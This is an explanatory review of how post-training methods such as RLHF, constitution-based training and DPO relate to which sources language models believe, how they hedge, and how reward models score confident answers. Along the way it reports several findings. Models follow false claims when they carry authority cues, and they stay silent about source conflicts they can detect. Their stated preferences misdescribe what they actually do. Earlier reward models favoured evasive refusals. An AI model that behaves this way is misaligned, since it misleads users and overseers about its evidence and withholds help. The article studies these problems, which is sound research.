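# Does the training method change what language models treat as trustworthy? Evidence on human feedback, constitutions, data and product design

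## What is being asked, and how the models are trained

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text based on the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model that is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Post-training is everything they then do to turn the base model into an assistant. Many assistants now search the web and report what they find, repeating some sources and leaving out others. They state some claims flatly and hedge others, which means adding words that lower the stated certainty, such as "possibly" or "I am not sure". Developers also use language models to grade answers, and the grades favour some wordings over others. How much of this behaviour comes from the training method, particularly the choice between human feedback and a written constitution,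 and how much comes from other differences between companies' products?

Take a question that Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, put to a small model: when did the first Pokémon game come out? The model received two documents, one with the date 1996 and one with 1989. Now suppose that two assistants from different companies read those same two pages. One answers "1996". The other answers that it was probably 1996, but that one of the pages has 1989. If the second company happens to train on a constitution, it is tempting to give the constitution the credit. But at least seven things could have produced the difference:

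- the pretraining text, which may have held more or less hedged writing;
- the preference data, meaning pairs of answers to one prompt with a label for the better one;
- the labeller, who may be a paid worker, an expert or another language model;
- the written principles or guidelines that the labeller applied;
- the algorithm that turned the labels into new weights (the weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts);
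- the prompt, including the system prompt, which is the developer's instructions placed before the conversation;
- the product around the model, such as its search tool and the page that displays its answers.

Most of these factors differ at once between two companies, so a comparison of their models is confounded. Any difference may be real, but nobody can attribute it to one cause.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, measured something close to the imagined case. They ran several AI agents on MoNaCo, a set of questions that take many steps of searching, and selected the questions on which each model had started with a confident wrong belief. Of the wrong final answers to these questions, 1.6% mentioned any remaining uncertainty for OpenAI's GPT-5, running in the open-source program OpenHands, and 13.9% did for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, running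 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers then added one short clause to each system prompt, asking the model to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. The figures rose to 60.7% for GPT-5 and 60.8% for Claude.

No weights changed between the two runs, so GPT-5 could already hedge, and one clause closed a gap that had looked like a difference between companies. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 30.1% to 23.2%. The cause of the original gap is unclear. Each of the two models ran in only one program, so their effects can't be separated from the program's, as Sun and colleagues point out. The selection rule also gave each model its own set of questions. The measure covers only wrong answers, so a model that hedged on everything would get a perfect score.

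Prompts don't always have this much effect. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same sets of conflicting passages and asked for short reports, with and without instructions to hedge. They measured the share of claims in each report that some passages supported and others contradicted. Under the most detailed instructions, the share fell from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. The choice of measure probably explains part of the contrast with MoNaCo. A report that attributes opposing views to different sources can read as balanced, but each view still counts as a contested claim.

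### Reading, writing and judging

The word "trustworthy" covers three behaviours that discussions of this subject often conflate. As a reader, a model chooses one source's claim over another's, which is what "believing" a source means here. The cleanest evidence of this is source preference, the change in a model's choice between two claims when only the named source changes. As a writer, a model words a claim to sound more or less certain, or more or less accessible. The evidence for this is a count of hedges and of strengtheners such as "certainly". As a judge, a model scores answers, either during training or in a test of another model. The evidence for this is the change in score when only the wording changes.

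Within a single answer, a model can follow one of two conflicting documents without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho looked for signals of both behaviours, choosing a document and mentioning the conflict, in the internal activations of Qwen 0.8B, a very small model. In a middle layer, around the point where the model produces its answer, they found a direction that tracked which document the answer would follow. Pushing the activations along it raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. The signal for whether the model would mention the conflict was weaker, sat in a later layer and appeared before the answer began. They then took 109 cases in which Qwen had ignored an explicit instruction to report any conflict. Steering it toward disclosure, with a second push against settling on one side, made it report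 the conflict in 46 of them. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, showed the same separation, though they did not try to steer its disclosure. Large models may be organised differently, but these results are enough to show that a model that picks the better source won't necessarily say that there was a choice.

Models can also recognise a problem when asked to judge it but leave it out when writing. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested conflicting instructions rather than conflicting sources by giving models two incompatible personas to adopt. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised some conflict in 96% of responses and called the two incompatible outright in 33%. When carrying out an ordinary task under the same instructions, they raised any tension in only 50% of responses and stated the incompatibility in 7%.

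A finding about one behaviour does not establish the others. For example, an experiment may show that a grading model marks down hedged answers, as many do. Whether an assistant trained on those grades hedges less also depends on how training uses the grades. Which sources the assistant believes is a separate question.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps in the basic form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes.

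First, developers fine-tune the base model on example answers. The examples come in a chat template, the fixed markup that divides a conversation into system, user and assistant messages. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not had this step, completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

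Second, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number standing for how much the labeller would like it. Usually it is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs the number. The standard assumption linking numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

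P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If A's reward is one unit higher, labellers should pick A 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward is a single number, so it doesn't score truth, confidence and readability separately. If labellers pick the more firmly worded answer more often, for whatever reason, firm wording raises the reward.

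Third, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without this penalty, the best strategy would be to produce only the highest-scoring text every time.

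Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs to make each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In theory it solves the same problem as RLHF, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The pairs can come from any labeller, human or machine.

### Training on a written constitution

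In constitution-based training, a written list or description of principles guides the model's revisions of its own answers, an AI's comparisons of answers, or both. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, developed at Anthropic, which used both.

The first stage starts with an assistant already trained with RLHF to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers give it a prompt meant to elicit a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it complies. They then have it criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They do this four times for each prompt, then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

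In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives both answers along with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it, as in RLHF.

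The 2022 constitution replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and its sixteen principles were about harm. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, which are the likely source of any preference for confident or accessible wording. Even if the resulting assistant hedged in an unusual way, the constitution would be only one possible cause.

### "Method" is a bundle

RLHF and constitution-based training sound like two settings of one switch. Laid side by side, the recipes differ in several respects at once:

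| Recipe | Who compares or grades answers | By what standard | How the result changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Labelling guidelines, plus the labeller's own taste | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| Constitution-based training, 2022 version | A language model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Sixteen principles for harmlessness, guidelines for helpfulness | Fine-tuning on self-revised answers, then as in RLHF |
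| DPO | Whoever labelled the pairs | Whatever that labeller applied | Direct update on the pairs |
| Reinforcement learning with rubrics | Usually a language model | A list of criteria, often written for each prompt | Reinforcement learning on the rubric score |

The columns can vary independently. A developer could give the constitution to human labellers, or run DPO on an AI's choices. An "RLHF versus constitution" comparison therefore covers whole rows, so it cannot identify which column caused a difference between the models.

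Each column can matter by itself. For labellers, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias, so any quirk of the AI labeller shows up throughout the data. Korbak and colleagues cite two early projects in which human labellers agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. They also warn that the choice of workers, their pay and their guidelines all affect the reward.

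The same training algorithm can encourage or discourage hedging, depending on the grading standard. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) include a verdict, "conflict_missed", for an answer that blends contradictory sources into one conclusion without qualification. Rewarding a model for avoiding that verdict would encourage it to hedge when sources conflict. By contrast, a rubric that Lambert reproduces for a request about museum artifacts gives credit for engaging language and for leaving out unnecessary details. Such criteria could count against a careful caveat if they were applied to a contested question.

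Something similar happened at Anthropic. In earlier work, the company simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. Bai and colleagues think this produced a lot of data favouring evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which the reward models then learned to score highly. For their later comparison tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. They believe this change narrowed the measured gap in harmlessness between their two kinds of RLHF model. One sentence of guidance probably changed how highly workers rated evasion, which is similar to hedging but not quite the same.

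### How the starting model and the reward combine

There is a formula for where this kind of training ends up if the optimisation works perfectly. In the form that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use, it is:

P_tuned(answer) = P_base(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β (beta) sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the starting model. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

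Suppose a base model answers a question plainly half the time and hedges the other half. Suppose also that β is 1, and that the plain answer earns a reward of 1 and the hedged answer earns 0. The plain answer's weight is then 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, and the hedged answer's is 0.5. The plain answer's share is 1.36 / 1.86, or 73%.

If the reward and β stay the same but the base model answers plainly only 20% of the time, the weights are 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, for the plain answer and 0.8 for the hedged one, so the plain share is 40%. The same preference data and algorithm have then produced one assistant that mostly answers plainly and another that mostly hedges, as in the opening case, but with no difference in method. To bring the second assistant up to 73%, the plain answer would need a reward advantage of about 2.4 units, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that labellers choose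 it 92% of the time.

The reward matters just as much, because with no difference in reward the two models would stay at 50% and 20%. The odds after training are the starting model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so neither pretraining nor feedback alone can be the general answer.

This version of the formula multiplies the reward by β, while Rafailov and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues divide by it, so a larger β in their papers means the reward has less effect. Real training only approximates the formula. The "base" is usually the model after fine-tuning on example answers, so a starting share of 20% may reflect the people who wrote those answers as much as the pretraining text. The starting share and the reward are also not wholly independent, because developers build reward models from language models. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base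 model affected the rewards even when the preference data were the same.

### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

Counting hedges shows only how certain a model sounds. To test whether that certainty is warranted, researchers measure calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

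Two scores are standard, and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use both. For expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

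ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual answers, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 of them right, and gives the other 50 with 55% confidence and gets 25 right. Each bin is off by five points, so the ECE is 0.05, and the Brier score is 0.1725. A second model gets the same 70 answers right but gives 70% confidence for every answer. Its ECE is zero, even though its confidence doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.21.

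Both scores need a number for confidence, which researchers can get in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to each answer letter in a multiple-choice test. They also ask the model whether an answer is true and use the probability of "true", ask it for a percentage, or have it pick a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to a number ("somewhat high" becomes 0.67). Neither score includes hedges in ordinary prose unless someone converts them to numbers too, so a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still write as if it were sure.

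## Which sources models believe when sources disagree

An assistant that searches the web often retrieves pages that contradict each other. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on which pages models believe, reported in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they searched Google for the claim and for its denial, took up to 20 results from each search, and extracted the 512-token passage from each page that best matched the question (tokens are words or word fragments). Two language models labelled each passage as arguing yes or no, and the researchers kept only the passages that both models labelled the same way. For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models tested, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

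The model then received a question, one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, and an instruction to use only the information in the text. The measure is a win rate:

win rate of a passage = contests in which the model gives that passage's answer / all contests the passage enters

Suppose a model is given a passage arguing yes alongside each of six passages arguing no, once in each order. If the model answers yes in nine of those twelve pairings, the first passage's win rate is 75%. Using both orders matters because models tend to favour the passage in a particular position.

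Relevance to the question mattered most. In all five models except GPT-4, passages whose text was more similar to the question won clearly more often. Neither readability, measured by sentence length and syllables per word, nor variety of vocabulary correlated with winning.

Correlations can mislead, so Wan and colleagues also had a language model edit the passages. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references, making the tone more objective or rewriting the passage in technical language mostly left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. But adding an opening line to say that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself, raised the win rate substantially, even though the line added no evidence.

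These results concern text rather than sources. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so a model usually couldn't tell a government site from a blog. All five models had also been through post-training, so the results don't show where the preference for relevance came from.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, instead varied the source and held the text fixed. They started from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one attribute at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. There was no right answer for a model to have memorised. The sources were also fictional: a civil registry in an invented town, an invented local newspaper, a private person with a common American name, or a social media user with a handle like @GrantedMortal7505.

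The model had to choose between answer A, from one table, and answer B, from the other. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability of A twice, with and without the sources, and defined source preference as the difference:

source preference = P(A, with sources shown) − P(A, with no sources shown)

Suppose two tables disagree about a fictional woman's birth year. Without sources, the model gives the year in table A a probability of 60%, perhaps because table A comes first. Naming a civil registry as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises that probability to 80%, a source preference of +20 points. With the tables in the opposite order, naming the sources raises the same year's probability from 40% to 56%, or +16 points. The average source preference is 18 points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the model's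 bias towards a position or a particular number.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models from four families: Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to a claim without one. The overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74. Within each type of source, models preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

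Four developers with four post-training recipes ended up with nearly the same ranking of sources, which suggests a common cause. The obvious candidate is the large amount of web text their models share. But the developers' post-training data may also have been similar, for instance if several rewarded answers that follow official documents. Schuster and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

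In a side experiment, they added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. Most models rarely chose it. Within the Qwen2.5 family, its average probability was 2.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 59.4% for the 32-billion one and 29.8% for the 72-billion one. A comparison of two companies' models could therefore show a large gap in how likely they are to abstain, in either direction, depending on the sizes chosen. Showing the sources made only a marginal difference for most models.

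### Repetition beats authority

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media users in three ways and measured how far each arrangement moved the source preference from its value in the ordinary two-table test.

| What supported the social media claim | Average shift, in points | Which side the models then preferred |
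|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
| One table, naming both users | 6.17 | Government |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

The models responded to repeated copies of the text rather than to the number of separate sources. If they had been counting sources, the second arrangement should have worked about as well as the first, and the third should have had no effect. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition moved them back toward their original preferences, but usually not far enough to restore the ranking.

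Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the set. They kept a frozen copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on 1,500 conflict pairs. The training loss was

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences in place. The second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. A further 200 training steps used the first term alone.

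The researchers trained the student model on claims from newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government claim conflicted with a claim that had no source. The original preference for the government claim in these conflicts fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model kept 72.5% of it.

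The remedy used training targets from the model's own earlier answers, with no human labeller, written principles or reward model. A short run on suitable data changed how the model reads, and labelling a product "RLHF" or "constitution" would not reveal such a change. So far this has been shown in only one small model, and part of the effect came from the prompt.

### Real names on identical text

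*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested real outlets, which have reputations that invented ones lack. The study gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content in different words, put a real outlet's name on each, and asked which story better met journalistic standards. It did the same with research papers and journals, and with products and online shops. It compared each source with every other source equally often and scored each by the share of comparisons it won. Because the content in each pair was equivalent, a score above half means the models favored the source's name.

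This is closer to judging than to believing, in the previous section's terms, because the model picks the better article, not the true claim. The pattern still resembles the one Schuster and colleagues found. Larger models had stronger preferences, and where models had strong preferences, their rankings correlated strongly. Khan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the models' training data include some of the same web text.

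They also tested a simple version of that explanation by counting how often each outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used pretraining collections. The counts did not predict the rankings. Fox News had high counts and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. Frequency alone therefore can't explain the rankings, but what the texts say about an outlet could still matter, as could post-training.

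The preferences depended heavily on context. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer BestBuy in 51% of comparisons for groceries and 97% for electronics. This is reasonable, and it means no single ranking describes what a model trusts. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which compares scientific with spiritual testimony, builds on these results by testing how a source label's effect reverses with the content of the statement.

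Some of the dependence was less reasonable. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name but in only 53% when it was identified by its X handle, so the preference depended partly on how the source was labeled.

Khan and colleagues then tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events, using AllSides' collection of one story per event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Telling the models not to favour any news source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. It seems easier to get a model to attend to something than to ignore it. In a separate task about choosing Amazon sellers, an instruction to prioritise price raised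 how often GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%.

A preference for well-known names is useful only if those names are reliable. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models believe reliable sources more, using 132 real news outlets with independent reliability ratings. They asked each of 13 models, up to GPT-5, for a numerical fact, told it that one of these outlets gave a different figure, and asked again. They measured how far the model believed the outlet by how much its answer changed. This change had almost no correlation with the outlet's rated reliability. Popularity had about twice as much effect as reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Some simple instructions helped, including asking the model to rate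 the source's reliability first.

This is compatible with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. They compared very different kinds of source, such as a government registry and an anonymous account, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets with each other. Both sets of results fit a model that has learned broad categories of source and which sources are famous, but little about which newspapers get their facts right.

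Models also describe their own preferences poorly. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was, and the ratings had little relation to which passages the models followed when passages conflicted. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and contrast. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's choices but was stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction, so an audit that relied only on stated preferences would get those cases backwards.

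### One base model, two kinds of post-training

Khan and colleagues' most relevant observation, which they report in a single sentence, is that two of their 12 models had markedly different source preferences even though both descend from the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta made one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its own instruction tuning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by fine-tuning the base on reasoning traces, which are worked answers written by its much larger model DeepSeek-R1. Copying a larger model's behaviour into a smaller one in this way is called distillation.

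Both models started from the same weights, so the difference between them must come from post-training, not the pretraining text. This is stronger evidence that post-training matters than any comparison between, say, a GPT model and a Qwen model, whose pretraining also differed.

This does not show that the training *method* matters, because the training data differed too. The two developers used different prompts and different example answers, written by different authors. If DeepSeek-R1 favours certain outlets, or tends to argue about a source before choosing it, a model trained to imitate its answers could pick up that tendency under any training algorithm. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, somebody would have to train the Llama base twice on the same examples and labels, changing only the update rule. Isolating the effect of the data would mean keeping the rule and changing the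 examples. Neither descendant was trained on a constitution, so this comparison provides no evidence on whether human feedback and written principles have different effects.

The difference between the two Llama models could also be due to chance. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, first trains one model several times on the same data with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. The Llama pair has no such baseline. The two models may also differ more in how strongly they prefer some outlets than in which ones they prefer, because Khan and colleagues mention the difference while describing how widely each model's preferences spread. Khan and colleagues make no claim about whether source preferences arise in pretraining or in post-training.

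*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that susceptibility to authority cues ranged from 17.4% in GPT-5.4 to 49.2% in Llama 3.1, and suggests that the post-training of leading closed models reduces the bias. That may be right, but the open models tested also had different pretraining and only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The abstention figures for Qwen2.5 show how much behaviour can change with size within a single family.

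### Source preferences before post-training

What the experiments so far lack is a base model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, come closest to supplying it. They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five lines of open models, including the base model of each line. The model answered a multiple-choice question, then saw the same question preceded by one sentence recommending a wrong answer. The speaker might be a professor who specialises in the topic, a stranger, or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". (The user was also among the speakers.)

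Changes in probability are a poor yardstick for this comparison, since post-training makes models much surer of their answers. A shift from 50% to 73% and a shift from 95% to 98% are about equally large in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, yet the first looks far more impressive. Yao and colleagues therefore worked in log-odds:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(recommended answer)

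push = gap without the sentence − gap with the sentence

If a model assigns a probability of 80% to its own answer and 10% to the wrong one, the gap is log 8, or 2.08. If a professor's recommendation changes these to 60% and 30%, the gap shrinks to log 2, or 0.69. The push is the difference between the two gaps, 1.39.

Every base model already ranked its sources, with the professor above the unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues picked ten comparisons, some between speakers and some between wordings, and checked on four datasets whether each base model ranked the pair in the same order as the released model trained from it. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases. The base models had not been trained on human feedback or a constitution, so the ordering must come from the pretraining text.

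The effect of post-training on the strength of these preferences varied by model family. Yao and colleagues compared each speaker with a sentence that merely mentions the answer, such as "One of the listed options is B". In the base models, the professor raised the answer's log-odds by about one unit more than such a mention did. Post-training increased this gap to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In Llama 3.1 the gap stayed roughly the same, both in Meta's Instruct model and in Tülu 3, which other developers built from the same base with a separate recipe.

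Two training recipes applied to the Llama 3.1 base left the credit models gave a professor almost unchanged, while Khan and colleagues found that two recipes applied to the same base produced clearly different preferences among outlets. The tasks differ, and so do the recipes, since only Khan and colleagues included the distilled model. Both findings are compatible with pretraining setting how models rank sources and the recipe affecting how strong those preferences are.

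The formula for ideal training from the previous section shows what a recipe must contain to change the strength. In log-odds, training adds β times the reward advantage of one answer over the other to the base model's gap. Subtracting the gap with the professor's sentence from the gap without it gives

push after training = push in the base model + β × (reward advantage of own answer without the sentence − its reward advantage with the sentence)

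If training rewards correct answers equally in both situations, the bracket is zero, so the model becomes more confident but the professor's influence stays the same. For that influence to grow, the data must favour the recommended answer more when a credible source supports it, as they would if labellers preferred answers that follow the documents provided. The Llama line fits the first pattern and the other three fit the second. In practice, what a model learns from one kind of prompt also affects how it responds to others, so this analysis suggests where to look in the data but doesn't prove what happened.

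Simply mentioning an answer accounts for a large part of all these effects. The sentence that only named an option had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a case in which the prompt gives a predictor's answer and states how often that predictor is right. A Gemma and a Qwen model both moved toward the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, and a predictor with a stated accuracy of 1% moved them more than one with 5%. Together with the copied tables and the added line about relevance, this suggests that some of what looks like trust is a language model's ordinary tendency to continue with text it has just processed.

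Yao and colleagues had each model weigh one source against its own answer, rather than two sources against each other as in the test by Schuster and colleagues. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues also read each answer from a single letter, so a model that reasons before answering might behave differently.

### Hedged and confident sources

In most of these experiments the source states its claim flatly. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied the wording. They took 3,462 facts and wrote a false version of each in 19 ways. "The capital of France might be London" is a weak version, the same sentence with "definitely" is a strong one, and others cite the World Factbook or somebody's brother. After reading one version, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the true capital and one about the false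 one. The score is the share of usable cases in which the model sided with the false claim:

context-following rate = answers that follow the claim / (answers that follow the claim + answers that keep the known fact)

Averaged over 16 models, hedged wording and reports of somebody's belief persuaded significantly less than a random ordering of the 19 types would predict, while appeals to authority persuaded significantly more. The strong wording, which added "definitely", had no significant effect in either direction. The measure is flawed because "Suppose London is the capital of France" also scored as persuasive, and a model can go along with a supposition without being convinced of it.

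Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with notes attached to trivia questions. They kept the wrong answer fixed and changed only how the note presented it, from a hedged suggestion to an attribution to a "verified source". In all five open models tested this way, the hedged note changed the fewest correct answers and the "verified" note the most, though the two wordings in between did not always fall in order. In seven of eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, the strongest note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted it. Because the notes vary certainty and authority together, the results can't show how much hedging reduces a note's influence when the source stays the same.

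Other results suggest that models don't always favor the more confident source. Wan and colleagues found that making a web page more confident either left its win rate unchanged or lowered it. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a professor or a stranger who "insisted" on an answer moved the models less than one who "said" it. When the user was the speaker, though, "I'm quite sure" moved the models more than "might be".

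These last comparisons were among the ten on which base models and their descendants almost always agreed, so the lower weight for hedged claims also predates post-training. However, Du and colleagues found that base models generally followed false claims as often as their instruction-tuned versions or more often, with Qwen3-8B as a notable exception. For two Llama models and one Gemma model, instruction tuning reduced this most for statements that varied in certainty. That category includes both "might" and "definitely", so the drop may reflect greater discounting of hedged claims, more resistance to both kinds of claim, or simply firmer prior answers.

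An older study suggests how models could learn such habits from pretraining text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 markers such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" into question-answering prompts and found that accuracy varied by more than 80%, depending on the marker. In a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to occur with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions. A model could learn from this pattern what usually follows a hedge without learning how reliable hedged statements are.

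It is reasonable to give less weight to a hedged claim, because "might" indicates that the speaker is less sure. Doing so becomes a problem when the hedged page is the more careful one and the blunt page is wrong. None of these experiments can test for that, because none varies hedging and the source's accuracy independently.

A source's description also affects the confidence a model states in its answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence containing the correct answer to a science question, presented as coming from either a reputable source or an anonymous post. The models stated higher confidence when the source was presented as reputable, but their accuracy and calibration did not always improve.

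Reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove this dependence on labels. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), researchers tested fact-checking models by swapping the trust labels on sources and leaving the evidence unchanged. In the main setting, every model became less confident and requested more searches when the labels were lowered, and did the opposite when they were raised. The swap changed between 3.8% and 22.6% of the Qwen3 models' verdicts, depending on the setting. In the 4-billion-parameter baseline, most of the changes were to or from abstaining, typically a switch to "not enough information" after the labels were lowered. Training with a reward for the final outcome had not prevented these changes.

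## How reward models score hedged and confident answers

A common explanation for why assistants sound so sure is that labellers prefer confident answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce them. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) states the strongest form of this view, calling confident fabrication "a structural consequence" of RLHF. The paper is a philosophical argument with no experiment of its own, and the explanation could fail at any step. Labellers might not care about confidence, the reward model might learn something else from their choices, or training might not make the assistant more confident even if the reward model scores confident answers higher.

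### What the human labels favour

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared models at different stages of training to find where the confidence came from. They tested models from 2023, so the results are dated, but later work builds on them. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with prompts meant to elicit expressions of certainty, then counted the hedges and strengtheners in the answers. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat models.

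The Llama 2 comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta also fine-tuned the chat models on example answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, treats pretraining text and fine-tuning data as further sources of bias in hedging. Not all finished assistants used more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 used the two about equally, and Claude Instant used more hedges. These results don't show that Anthropic's constitution made the difference, because the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta trained on human feedback, also used more hedges.

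Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on preference data. They used it to score replies to questions about capital cities, each only an opening phrase such as "I think it's". The average reward was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means labellers would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

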